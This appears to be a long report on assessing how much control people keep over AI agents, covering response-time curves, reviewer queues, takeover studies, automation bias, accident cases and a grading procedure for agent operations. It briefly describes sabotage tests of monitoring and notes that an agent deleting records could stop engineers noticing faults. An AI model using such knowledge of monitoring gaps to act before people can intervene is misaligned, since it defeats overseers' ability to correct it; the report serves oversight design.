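Tests with planted errors can overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If a company plants an error in every tenth invoice although real errors turn up once a month, the accountant checking them will probably be more alert than usual during the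 test. Planting fewer errors over a longer period gives a more accurate result, as long as they are about as hard to spot as real ones.

According to Carlucci and colleagues, AI developers already run a similar test in which they tell an agent to sabotage a piece of code and check whether their monitoring detects it. To test the people as well, a developer would have to give some of the sabotaged code to reviewers who don't know about the exercise.

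### Calculating how often people will be late

Nuclear engineers turn response times into probabilities with a time-reliability curve, which gives the chance that a crew has still not responded after a certain time. A common version assumes that response times follow a lognormal distribution, in which most people respond fairly soon but a few take very long. It needs only two numbers: the median response time *m*, which half the responses beat, and the spread *σ*. If the time available is *t*, then

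P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which can be looked up in a table or a spreadsheet. With a median of 10 minutes and a spread of 0.8, the results are:

| Time available | Late responses |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.8% |
| 5 minutes | 81% |
| 10 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 8.5% |
| 60 minutes | 1.3% |

When people have thirty minutes for a job that typically takes ten, about one response in twelve still comes too late. They would need about 64 minutes to reduce late responses to 1%.

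Making response times more consistent can reduce late responses more than making them shorter. With 30 minutes available, staff who halve their median time from ten minutes to five cut late responses from 8.5% to 1.3%. If they keep the ten-minute median but halve the spread to 0.4, only 0.3% of responses are late, because far fewer are very slow. When only five minutes are available, the same reduction in spread raises late responses from 81% to 96%, because fewer responses are much faster than the median.

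The time available also varies. If its median is 30 minutes and its spread is 0.6, late responses rise from 8.5% to about 14%. An assessor who uses a single typical value will miss this increase.

The evidence behind these curves is uneven. The curve in an early method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), is based on expert opinion. The later Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) model draws on experiments with reactor crews in simulators during the 1980s. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) compared the model's predictions with timings from a full-scale simulator and supported its basic framework. But the results depended heavily on how the analyst classified the operators' behaviour, and the comparison cast doubt on the methods for estimating the median.

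The curves also leave out people who respond in time but do the wrong thing. Newer methods from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimate the chance of running out of time and the chance of a mistake in thinking separately, then combine the two. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) sets out one of these methods. If 8.5% of responses are late and 5% of the others are wrong, about 13% fail in total. The chance of running out of time is still so hard to estimate that the NRC funded a national laboratory to evaluate ways of estimating it.

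### The time multipliers in SPAR-H

SPAR-H, an older NRC method, needs much less data. For diagnosing a problem, it starts with a 1% chance of failure and multiplies this by factors for conditions such as stress, training and the time available. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, give the time multipliers for a reactor that is producing power. The last column shows the chance of failure if all other conditions are normal:

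| Time available for diagnosis | Multiplier | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Too little, whatever the operators do | None | 100% |
| About two-thirds of the average time required | 10 | 10% |
| Enough on average | 1 | 1% |
| Up to twice the normal time required, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| More than twice the normal time required, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.01% |

SPAR-H gives a much lower chance of failure than the curve does. If the crew in the earlier example had two-thirds of the average time, they would be late in more than half of cases according to the curve, but SPAR-H gives only a 10% chance of failure.

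Laumann and Rasmussen also consider parts of the scale too optimistic. They note that THERP gives a 50% chance of failure during the first ten minutes after an alarm, a step that SPAR-H omits. They suggest adding a multiplier of 50 for extreme time pressure, which would bring SPAR-H's figure to 50% too, and dropping the 0.01 multiplier. They present these changes as work in progress. They also warn that analysts may count time pressure twice, under both time and stress, and that the guidelines contain little advice on estimating how long a task takes.

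Engineers developed the curves and SPAR-H for trained crews following written procedures in a control room, and did not validate either for people supervising AI. Assessors can use the curve's formula, but should get the median and spread from their own drills. SPAR-H's multipliers are useful mainly as a reminder that the chance of failure rises steeply when time is short.

### How workload causes delay

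A supervisor who is busy with something else can't start on a new problem at once. Suppose a reviewer clears 30 requests an hour, or one every two minutes on average. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the simplest queueing model gives

average time per request = 1 / (requests cleared per hour − requests arriving per hour)

This time includes waiting. When 24 requests arrive each hour, the average is one-sixth of an hour, or ten minutes. When 29 arrive, it is a full hour. The same model gives the share of requests that take longer than half an hour:

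| Requests arriving per hour | Average time per request | Share taking over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 minutes | Under 0.1% |
| 20 | 6 minutes | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 27 | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 29 | 60 minutes | 61% |

If the agent waits for approval before it acts, a long queue only delays the work. But if the agent acts straight away and the reviewer has half an hour to reverse the action, five more requests an hour turn mostly immediate control into mostly delayed control, even though the reviewer is as quick and careful as before and the agent makes no more errors per request. A second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the average time at 29 requests an hour from 60 minutes to less than three.

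The one-hour average is a long-run figure. With arrivals so close to capacity, the queue would take days of continuous work to build up fully, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue will have shorter waits. Requests that arrive in bursts make the waits longer. Reviewers may also keep up by checking less carefully, which keeps waiting times low but lets more errors through, so a company should run planted-error tests when its reviewers are busy as well as when they are not.

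Carlucci and colleagues expect this pressure to grow at AI developers as agents produce more code for the same number of reviewers. They recommend that developers tell auditors how much work agents produce relative to review capacity and how much time passes between an alert and an intervention. Filtering can keep the queue short. At Anthropic, automated filters reduce the cases to about thirty summaries a week for human review. People can read that many carefully, but they can only notice faults that the filters pass on.

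### How quickly people take over

The best measurements of takeover times come from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take control from an automated car. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or another device, and less time when the situation was urgent or they had practised.

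Many of those experiments involved emergencies, in which people hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no immediate danger. The drivers needed between about 2 and 26 seconds, so a design that gives everyone the average time would give many of them too little.

A driver who has taken hold of the wheel may not yet be in full control. In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after a car handed control back to them. An assessor who stops timing when the driver touches the wheel will therefore underestimate the time needed.

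Similar problems arise in nuclear plants. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, used the hazard analysis method STPA to study handovers of control between AI and human operators. The AI may ask for help too late, and the operator may respond late, take over without understanding the state of the reactor, or fail to complete the takeover. The paper cites a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, when an incomplete switch from automatic to manual operation of the control rods let reactor power rise rapidly within about 40 seconds.

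### Why supervisors miss problems

People who only watch a system tend to lose track of what it is doing, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on it most understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after it failed. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from working actively to watching passively. A drill should therefore interrupt people after hours of ordinary supervision, because an operator who is fresh and expecting the interruption will respond faster.

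Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid too much. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with a usually reliable automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, although their instruments showed everything they needed. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

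Experts can also be misled by wrong suggestions from an AI system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced radiologists both gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%. The radiologists had no time limit, so extra time alone would not have solved the problem.

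Carlucci and colleagues suspect that something similar happens when people review an agent's code. The agent explains its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first may look for signs that it is right instead of examining the code independently. They inferred this from the structure of the review process and haven't observed how often it happens.

Evidence on people supervising AI agents is newer and comes partly from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch and step in rather than approve actions in advance. This may be a sensible use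 of their attention, but it makes their control depend more on how quickly they notice a problem. The figures don't show whether they interrupted in time.

Anthropic also reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This could mean that people approve without reading, or that most requests are harmless. Planting bad requests among the real ones would help show which, since a careful reviewer would reject the planted requests and still approve nearly all the others.

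### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had an automated system called MCAS, which was conventional software, not AI. It pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing expected the pilots to recognise the problem and counteract it.

The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) says Boeing's safety assessment assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, in line with federal guidance. Boeing already had contrary evidence from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic.

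In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157.

In a 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had tested its assumptions about pilots' reactions by simulating MCAS moving the aircraft's tail surface, but not the sensor failure that could cause this movement. In the accidents, the failure also made the pilots' control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The crews had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first, so they needed more time to notice and decide than pilots who faced only the MCAS movement.

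Another Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They switched off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail surface and landed safely. Some pilots could therefore handle the fault, but the safety assessment needed to allow for those who would take much longer to respond.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

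According to the NTSB's final report (2019), the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its sensors first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and failed to predict her path. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, so the operator heard a warning 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

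At that speed, the brakes had to be on by about 1.4 seconds before the impact for the car to stop in time. The software registered an emergency only after that point, and the warning came more than a second too late. The operator could therefore have prevented the collision only by noticing Herzberg without the warning. Counting from the sensors' first detection, she had about 4.2 seconds to notice, decide and brake, or less if she couldn't see as far in the dark as the sensors' range.

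The operator had been looking down towards a phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly and doing too little to keep its operators attentive. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each test car from two to one.

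A driver who took over in 2.7 seconds, the average in Zhang and colleagues' review, could have braked in time in Tempe. But takeover experiments usually measure that time from the moment the car issues a takeover request. Nobody in Tempe could rely on such a request, so Uber's safety case needed evidence that a person who had spent hours watching a car drive itself would still be looking at the road.

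## Choosing a scale and assigning the level

After measuring the time available and the time needed, an assessor has to convert them into a level. Most published scales are of little help because they measure how much of the work a machine does by itself rather than what a person can still change.

### What the published scales measure

The best-known scale, from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), lists ten ways to divide work between a person and the computer in a remotely operated underwater machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reworded it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). Some engineering standards also include scales. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, has software control categories, the car-safety standard ISO 26262 has controllability classes, and J3016, from the engineering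 association SAE International, has levels of driving automation.

Newer scales deal with AI directly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) names each level after the user's role. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a scale for financial institutions that scores an agent's autonomy and separately sorts its tools by what they can change. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) uses an autonomy scale as one of four criteria for deciding who may access a system. For medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), distinguishes three types of control.

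| Scale | Levels | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, in the 2000 wording | 1: the computer gives no help. 2–4: it offers all the options, a few, or one. 5: it acts if the human approves. 6: it acts unless the human vetoes within a restricted time. 7–9: it acts and informs the human always, on request, or at its own discretion. 10: it acts alone and ignores the human. | Autonomy, and time at level 6 only |
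| MIL-STD-882E | 1: software acts with no possibility of planned, safe intervention. 2: it acts but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms. 3: it issues commands that something or someone else must complete. 4: it supplies safety-related information. 5: it has no effect on safety. | Autonomy and time |
| ISO 26262 | C0: controllable in general. C1: at least 99% of people can avoid harm. C2: at least 90%. C3: fewer than 90%. | Time and constraint together, as one success rate |
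| SAE J3016 | 0: warnings and momentary help only. 1: the car steers or controls its speed. 2: it does both while the driver supervises. 3: it drives, and the driver takes over on request. 4: it needs no driver in set conditions. 5: it needs no driver anywhere. | Autonomy |
| Feng and colleagues | 1, operator: the user directs everything. 2, collaborator: both plan and act. 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for advice. 4, approver: the user mainly gives or refuses approval. 5, observer: the user only monitors. | Autonomy |
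| RAPS | Direct: the device waits for a human before continuing. Supervisory: it acts, and a human can intervene. None: it acts, and no human can intervene in time. | Autonomy and time |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Autonomy 1: a human approves every action. 2: actions proceed after a timeout. 3: a human reviews logs daily. 4: a human sees only exceptions. 5: nobody reviews individual actions. Tools 1–2: read-only. 3: reversible changes. 4: irreversible changes. | Autonomy, and constraint through the tool classes |
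| Toh and Jain | 0: the system only answers prompts. 1: it uses tools with human confirmation. 2: it carries out plans with human checkpoints. 3: it works for long periods with delegated authority. 4: it can acquire resources, create other agents or change its own deployment. | Autonomy |

An autonomy scale such as the SAE levels reveals little about human control. At level 3 the driver has to take over when the car signals, but the level doesn't specify how many seconds she gets. She could have enough time to recover full control in one level 3 car but be handed control just before a crash in another.

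Feng and colleagues deliberately measure only autonomy, which they define as how far developers design an agent to work without its user. They point out that an agent whose only tool is a calculator can be highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised. Such an agent may have no consequential operations to grade on the ladder of control. Their "user" can also be another AI agent, so an agent at the lowest level of autonomy might take all its orders from software, with no person involved.

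A user's role partly shows how much they can constrain the agent. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any moment, while a consultant may only be able to pause it and ask for changes. The collaborator role therefore better suits someone who needs to correct a bad transfer immediately.

Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 gives the human time to stop the computer, but the wording about how much time changed. In 1978, the computer informed the human "in plenty of time to stop it", which would usually amount to immediate control. In the 2000 wording, the human gets a restricted time to veto, which may give her immediate control if it is an hour but probably gives her none if it is two seconds. Control at Narayanan and Nagaraj's second level also depends on the length of the timeout, so anyone who reports either level should state how long the human has to intervene.

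The military categories separate software that leaves time to intervene from software that doesn't. However, the intervention may come from a mechanical cut-out, so category 2 doesn't guarantee that a person can act. The categories are also numbered in the opposite direction to the ladder. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) explains that a lower category means greater autonomy and more work for engineers to show that the software is reliable. Category 1 therefore corresponds most closely to Level 4, though it is easy to match the scales by number by mistake in a spreadsheet.

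ISO 26262 comes closest to measuring whether intervention works, because its classes depend on how many people could avoid the harm. The staff in the earlier example, who responded too late in 8.5% of cases, would be in class C2 if they made no other mistakes. But a C2 rating doesn't show whether people failed because they were too slow or because they had no effective way to respond, so an engineer can't use it to decide whether to improve the warning or the brakes.

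Actions by people who have no control over the car can also count towards controllability. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of a pedestrian who jumps out of the way. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* takes the 90% figure for C2 from an annex to the standard, but warns that engineers have to make many assumptions even with the annex.

The medical scale is the closest of these to the working ladder. Its "no control" means the user cannot intervene in time, which is almost the definition of Level 4. The scale has no separate category for a user who intervenes late or needs someone's permission, so Levels 1, 2 and 3 could all count as supervisory control. RAPS also doesn't treat "no control" as necessarily bad. A surgeon may react too slowly to supervise an eye-surgery robot from moment to moment, and the patient may be safer if staff instead monitor the robot's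 results over many operations.

Few of the scales deal with constraint, perhaps because it depends on what an action does and not on who decides to take it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explicitly separates whether a human must approve an action, which is a matter of autonomy, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the tool and on how difficult or expensive that is in practice.

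Assessors should also check which edition of a standard they are using. The military standard dates from 2012, and its current version is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), known as Change 1. Part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), which contains the controllability classes, is still the published edition, but ISO has marked it for revision. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page from Germany's standards institute, lists the new Part 3 as a working draft. The draft of Part 6 in ISO's *Road vehicles*, which covers software, has reached the stage where ISO's members comment on it. The controllability classes may change, since EE World Online's *What are ASILs and how do they work?* reports that automated vehicles are leading engineers to reconsider a definition based on a human driver. The SAE levels in the table follow the 2021 edition.

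A customer or regulator may require an organisation to use one of these scales. The organisation can still grade human control separately, and it should avoid converting one grade into the other. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for instance, adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises. That is a reasonable default, but the safeguards an observer needs also depend on whether they have an hour or a second to stop a payment.

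### Grading each operation

One product can contain operations at several levels. RAPS calls a medical device "hybrid" if its user can control some functions but not others. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* gives similar examples of weapons. Some precision-guided munitions move and trigger themselves, but a human chooses the target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets automatically, but its other main functions are not autonomous. Assigning a single level to either weapon would hide the function that matters most.

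The word "agent" is no more informative. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, observe that people use it both for a system that calls on a tool and for one that independently pursues an objective over many steps. An assessor should therefore start with what the system can do in its particular setting. The procedure is:

1. List the system's consequential operations and the serious harm that each could do.
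2. Grade the time people have to prevent that harm.
3. Separately, grade what constrains their intervention.
4. Assign the operation the worse of the two grades.

The two grades need thresholds, and the following ones are a reasonable starting point:

| Grade | Time | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% of responses take effect within half the time available | The stop prevents all serious harm, needs nobody else's consent and does no serious harm itself |
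| 2 | 95% of responses prevent most of the harm, but they miss the limit for grade 1 | Not used |
| 3 | Between 5% and 95% of responses prevent most of the harm | The stop is only partial, needs someone else's consent or does serious harm itself |
| 4 | Fewer than 5% of responses prevent most of the harm | Nobody has a means of changing the outcome |

Half the available time is a safety margin, because real faults are often harder to recognise than those in drills. People who would stop the harm with only seconds left therefore get a 2, even though they might prevent all of it.

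Constraint has no grade 2 because Level 2 means that intervention is late rather than limited. The ladder also has no separate level for people who succeed only some of the time. They get grade 3, for partial control, which seems fairer than calling their control nonexistent. The assessor should write the success rate next to the grade, because success in 90% of cases is very different from success in 10%.

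Confirming a figure of 95% directly takes many drills. If staff meet the limit in 59 drills out of 59, an assessor can be 95% confident that they would meet it at least 95% of the time. Ten successes out of ten would be consistent with a true rate as low as 74%. A company that can't run 59 drills can fit a time-reliability curve to fewer, but then the grade depends on how accurately the curve predicts unusually slow responses.

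### Why the worse grade should decide

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, people can intervene only if they have enough information to recognise the problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping it. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. An engineer who can see a fault clearly and has an hour to respond still can't stop it if she has no access to the system.

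Suppose that staff recognise a fault in 99% of cases, have enough time to act in 99%, and have a stop command that works in 5%. The average of these figures is 68%, but staff can stop the system in at most 5% of cases because they need all three. The chance that several things all happen is never greater than the chance of the least likely one, so the worst factor sets an upper limit on control, which an average can far exceed.

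A weighted score has the same weakness as a plain average. Narayanan and Nagaraj calculate an agent's risk as

risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

where impact runs from 1 to 10, autonomy from 1 to 5, and the tool score adds up a weight for each tool, to a maximum of 20. An agent that scores at least 28.5 belongs to Tier 1, the riskiest, and one below 15.2 belongs to Tier 3. Consider an agent with an impact of 9 and four tools for irreversible actions such as wire transfers, which give it the maximum tool score. If a human approves every action, its autonomy is 1 and its risk is 13.4, so it lands in the lowest tier. This might be right if the approver examines each transfer. If she approves them without looking, the formula has let an approval step that exists only on paper cancel out the irreversible tools.

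Adding up tool scores can also mislead. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulated inventory, a document indexer with 60 read-only tools gets the maximum tool score of 20, while an agent that executes trades gets 13. The other half of the formula corrects this, giving the trading agent a risk of 35.2 and the indexer 9.2. Grading each agent by its most dangerous tool would have ranked them correctly without that correction.

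Toh and Jain avoid the problem by giving a system the highest tier that any of their criteria indicates. If a developer declares that a system is for education but its autonomy indicates a higher tier, the system gets the higher tier. Srivastava and Sah's automation model, discussed earlier, also takes the highest of its scores.

The weakest-link rule can still be too lenient because it considers only the worst factor. If recognition, time and means are each adequate in 80% of cases, and are independent, all three are adequate in only 51% of cases, but the rule gives 80%. Timing complete drills from fault to stop reveals some of this overestimate, because participants have to overcome every obstacle in turn.

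In other cases the rule is too strict. Suppose a company can immediately freeze 98% of the money its agent might misdirect, but needs a partner bank's consent to freeze the remaining 2%. Under the rule this is constrained control, the same level as if the company needed consent to freeze all of it, even though most people would much rather be customers of a company that can freeze 98% immediately.

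The best remedy is usually to split the operation. Payments inside the company's own network can then be graded Level 1 and payments through the partner bank Level 3. The split also shows the company where control is weaker, which it could address by, for instance, capping how much the agent may send through the partner. But a manager who wants good grades could keep splitting an operation until no part seems serious enough to need a grade. Assessors should split an operation only where the parts have different deadlines or means of intervention, and should judge the worst outcome of all the parts together. If an operation can't be split, it keeps the worse grade, with a note of how much harm people can prevent immediately.

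### Example: an agent at a payment company

Suppose a payment company gives an AI agent access to its production systems, which handle customers' money. The agent can release payments, change how payments are routed between banks and delete records. In unannounced drills, half of the on-call engineers' responses took effect within 6 minutes, 95% within 14 minutes and 99% within 19 minutes.

A released payment settles after 30 minutes, and 95% of responses take effect within 14 minutes. Releasing payments therefore gets a 1 for time, but with only one minute to spare, because the limit for that grade is half the time available. It also gets a 1 for constraint, because the engineers can cancel every pending payment without asking anyone, and cancelling only delays the genuine ones. These grades make the level immediate control.

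The routing determines which partner bank carries a payment. A wrong change does no serious harm until the first payments miss a deadline four hours later. Reversing it nearly always takes less than an hour, including the partner bank's reply, so the time grade is 1. But the bank can refuse the reversal, so the constraint grade is 3, and changing the routing is at Level 3.

When the agent deletes records, the system erases the last copy one minute later. An engineer could cancel the deletion by herself and lose nothing, so the constraint grade is 1. However, if the response times follow the lognormal curve from the previous section, only one response in several thousand would come within a minute, so the time grade and the level are both 4.

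| Operation | Time available | Time grade | Constraint grade | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing payments | 30 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changing routing | 4 hours | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Deleting records | 1 minute | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Averaging the two grades for deletion would give 2.5, which implies fairly good control even though nobody can stop it. Averaging the agent's three levels gives about 2.7, which describes none of its operations. If a form has room for only one number, the company should enter 4 and name the operation responsible.

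Different thresholds change some of these results:

| Threshold | Releasing payments | Changing routing | Deleting records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of responses within half the time available | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 99% of responses within half the time available | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 95% of responses within a third of the time available | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| As in the first row, but consent doesn't count as a constraint if the partner almost never refuses | 1 | 1 | 4 |

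The payments drop to Level 2 under either of the stricter time limits, although neither the agent nor the engineers have changed. Someone who has already seen the results can pick the threshold that gives the grade she wants, so the company should set its thresholds before it grades anything.

The last row depends on what "almost never" means. If it means a refusal rate below 5%, the partner bank would have to agree to 59 requests in a row to show this with 95% confidence. After 40 agreements in a row, the true refusal rate could still be about 7%. Even a perfect record might come from small requests on quiet days, and the bank could respond differently if the company asked it to reverse a thousand changes during a crisis. A contract that obliges the bank to reverse any change on request would be better evidence.

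The deletions would not qualify for Level 1 under any plausible threshold. To reach Level 1 with the same engineers, the company would have to keep the last copy for at least 28 minutes, which is twice the time within which 95% of responses arrive.

The three operations can also affect one another. If the engineers detect wrong payments by checking the records, an agent that deletes those records could prevent them from noticing in time. The Level 1 rating for payments is therefore correct only if the engineers have another source of information, such as a log that the agent can't alter. Assessors should check whether each operation could disable the means of stopping another.

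### How consistently people assign grades

A scale is of limited use if two people grade the same system differently. In *Classifying AI Systems*, Aiken (2021) tested whether people grade systems alike, working at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She recruited 361 people through an online marketplace for small tasks and gave them short descriptions of systems such as a missile defence system, a credit scorer and an iceberg detector. Each person classified several systems using one of four frameworks, which produced 1,831 classifications. Aiken called a classification consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level, and accurate if that level also matched the experts' choice.

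People judged a system's impact much better than its autonomy. Using the best of the three simpler frameworks, which had three levels for each, people consistently agreed on the impact of five out of eight systems but on the autonomy of only two. The average person matched the experts on 73% of impact levels and 48% of autonomy levels, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

Agreement didn't guarantee accuracy. People using the most detailed framework consistently agreed on the autonomy of only one system, a program that predicts drug interactions. 76% of them rated its autonomy as medium, while the experts rated it low.

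Aiken found that people using the same framework were more consistent and accurate when they had a summary table of the levels. Classifications also varied more when a system's description left out what it was used for. The most common criticism of the frameworks was unclear definitions, followed by a lack of examples.

Descriptive labels seemed to help too. The best simple framework named its autonomy levels "action", "decision" and "perception", after what the system could do without a human, while the weakest used "high", "medium", "low" and "none". But the weakest framework also had longer definitions and an extra level, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. A third framework, with shorter definitions and the labels "significant", "some" and "minimal", was about as accurate on average as the best one.

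These were mostly members of the public, who spent less than 11 minutes on average on the whole survey. Professional assessors with access to a system's documentation should do better. Aiken also tested 11 US government employees, who matched the experts slightly more often than the public did but were again more consistent about impact than about autonomy. Eleven people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the experts who supplied the correct answers sometimes disagreed.

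Aiken tested autonomy, not human control, so her results apply to the ladder only indirectly. They suggest its users should replace words such as "timely" with facts anyone can check, like the proportion of drills completed within 15 minutes, and keep a few graded examples at hand. Two assessors should also grade each operation independently before comparing results. If one assigns a 1 and the other a 3, they may have assumed different things about who can authorise a stop, and a phone call to the person on duty may settle the question.

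Asking users how much control they have is less reliable than watching them exercise that control. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some people using AI agents misunderstood when they needed to take over. A user like that might sincerely report that she can intervene at any time.

### When to grade again

A grade describes an operation as it was on the day of the assessment. Four kinds of change should lead the company to grade it again, preferably before the change takes effect:

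- **New permissions.** The agent may gain operations that nobody has graded. A new permission can also weaken control over an old operation, as when an agent that releases payments becomes able to edit the log in which engineers would see them.
- **Higher volume.** Besides lengthening reviewers' queues, more work may raise the severity of a fault, because more money moves before anyone reacts.
- **A new model.** A faster model leaves people less time, and one that makes different mistakes may take them longer to notice. The company should also check that its stop command still halts everything the agent has started.
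- **Fewer staff.** If only one engineer is on call at night and responses take twice as long, 95% of them take effect within 28 minutes instead of 14. Releasing payments is then at Level 2 at night, even if it stays at Level 1 during the day.

The company needs to repeat only the parts of the assessment that a change affects. After a staffing change, it can keep its list of operations and rerun the drills. After a change of permissions, it should start by revising the list. A new model needs at least new tests of how quickly people notice its errors and how quickly the model stops.

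Model changes are easy to miss because an outside supplier often makes them. Narayanan and Nagaraj note that a bank's own change controls may not register a supplier's update. They propose software that checks for new versions, suspends the affected agent and returns it to service only after it passes its tests again. The software would also scan an agent's configuration whenever someone edits it, which would reveal new tools and permissions.

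They extend the same approach to agents that depend on one another. In their simulation, when one of 17 agents fails its tests, the system also blocks the six that rely on that agent's output, directly or indirectly. A company could use this map of dependencies to decide what to regrade. If the payments agent gets its account numbers from another agent, a change to that other agent could affect how soon anyone notices a wrong payment.

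Some changes happen outside the company. A payment network might start settling within seconds instead of 30 minutes, which would move the release of payments from Level 1 to Level 4. A partner bank might end an agreement to reverse changes on request. Staff may not notice these changes, so each grade should also have an expiry date.

Good performance can also be a reason to regrade. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers use an agent's record to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of fixing its autonomy permanently. A good record is evidence that the agent rarely fails, but it doesn't give anyone more time to correct the failures that remain. If the payment company stops requiring approval because the agent has made no mistakes for six months, it should grade the operation as it will run without the approval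 step.

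## Turning the level into oversight requirements

The oversight an operation needs depends on both the level of control and the severity of the possible harm. If nobody can stop an agent from sending a customer the wrong newsletter, a company can accept Level 4. If the agent sets doses of medicine, even Level 1 requires good evidence that the nurse's stop button works. Safety engineers therefore use a table with the degree of control on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell lists the testing, evidence and supervision required for that combination.

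### The military software table

The most direct example is the US military's MIL-STD-882E. The original version, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), sorts possible accidents into four severity categories. A catastrophic accident could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could permanently disable someone, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could keep an injured person off work or cost at least $100,000, and anything less severe is negligible.

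Crossing these with the software control categories gives a criticality index from 1 to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no safe intervention possible | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2: time for independent safeguards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3: someone or something else completes the command | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4: supplies information only | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
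| 5: no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how thoroughly engineers must check the software, which is called the level of rigour. At index 1, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis too. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further.

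Suppose the payment company's agent could cause a $3 million loss by deleting records, a severity rated critical. Nobody can cancel a deletion in time, so the software is in category 1 and gets an index of 1. If the company keeps the last copy for longer and adds an independent mechanism that blocks mass deletions, the software moves to category 2 and its index becomes 2. If the possible loss were $10 million, the index would stay at 1 despite these changes. Moving from category 1 to category 2 reduces the required work only when the severity is critical.

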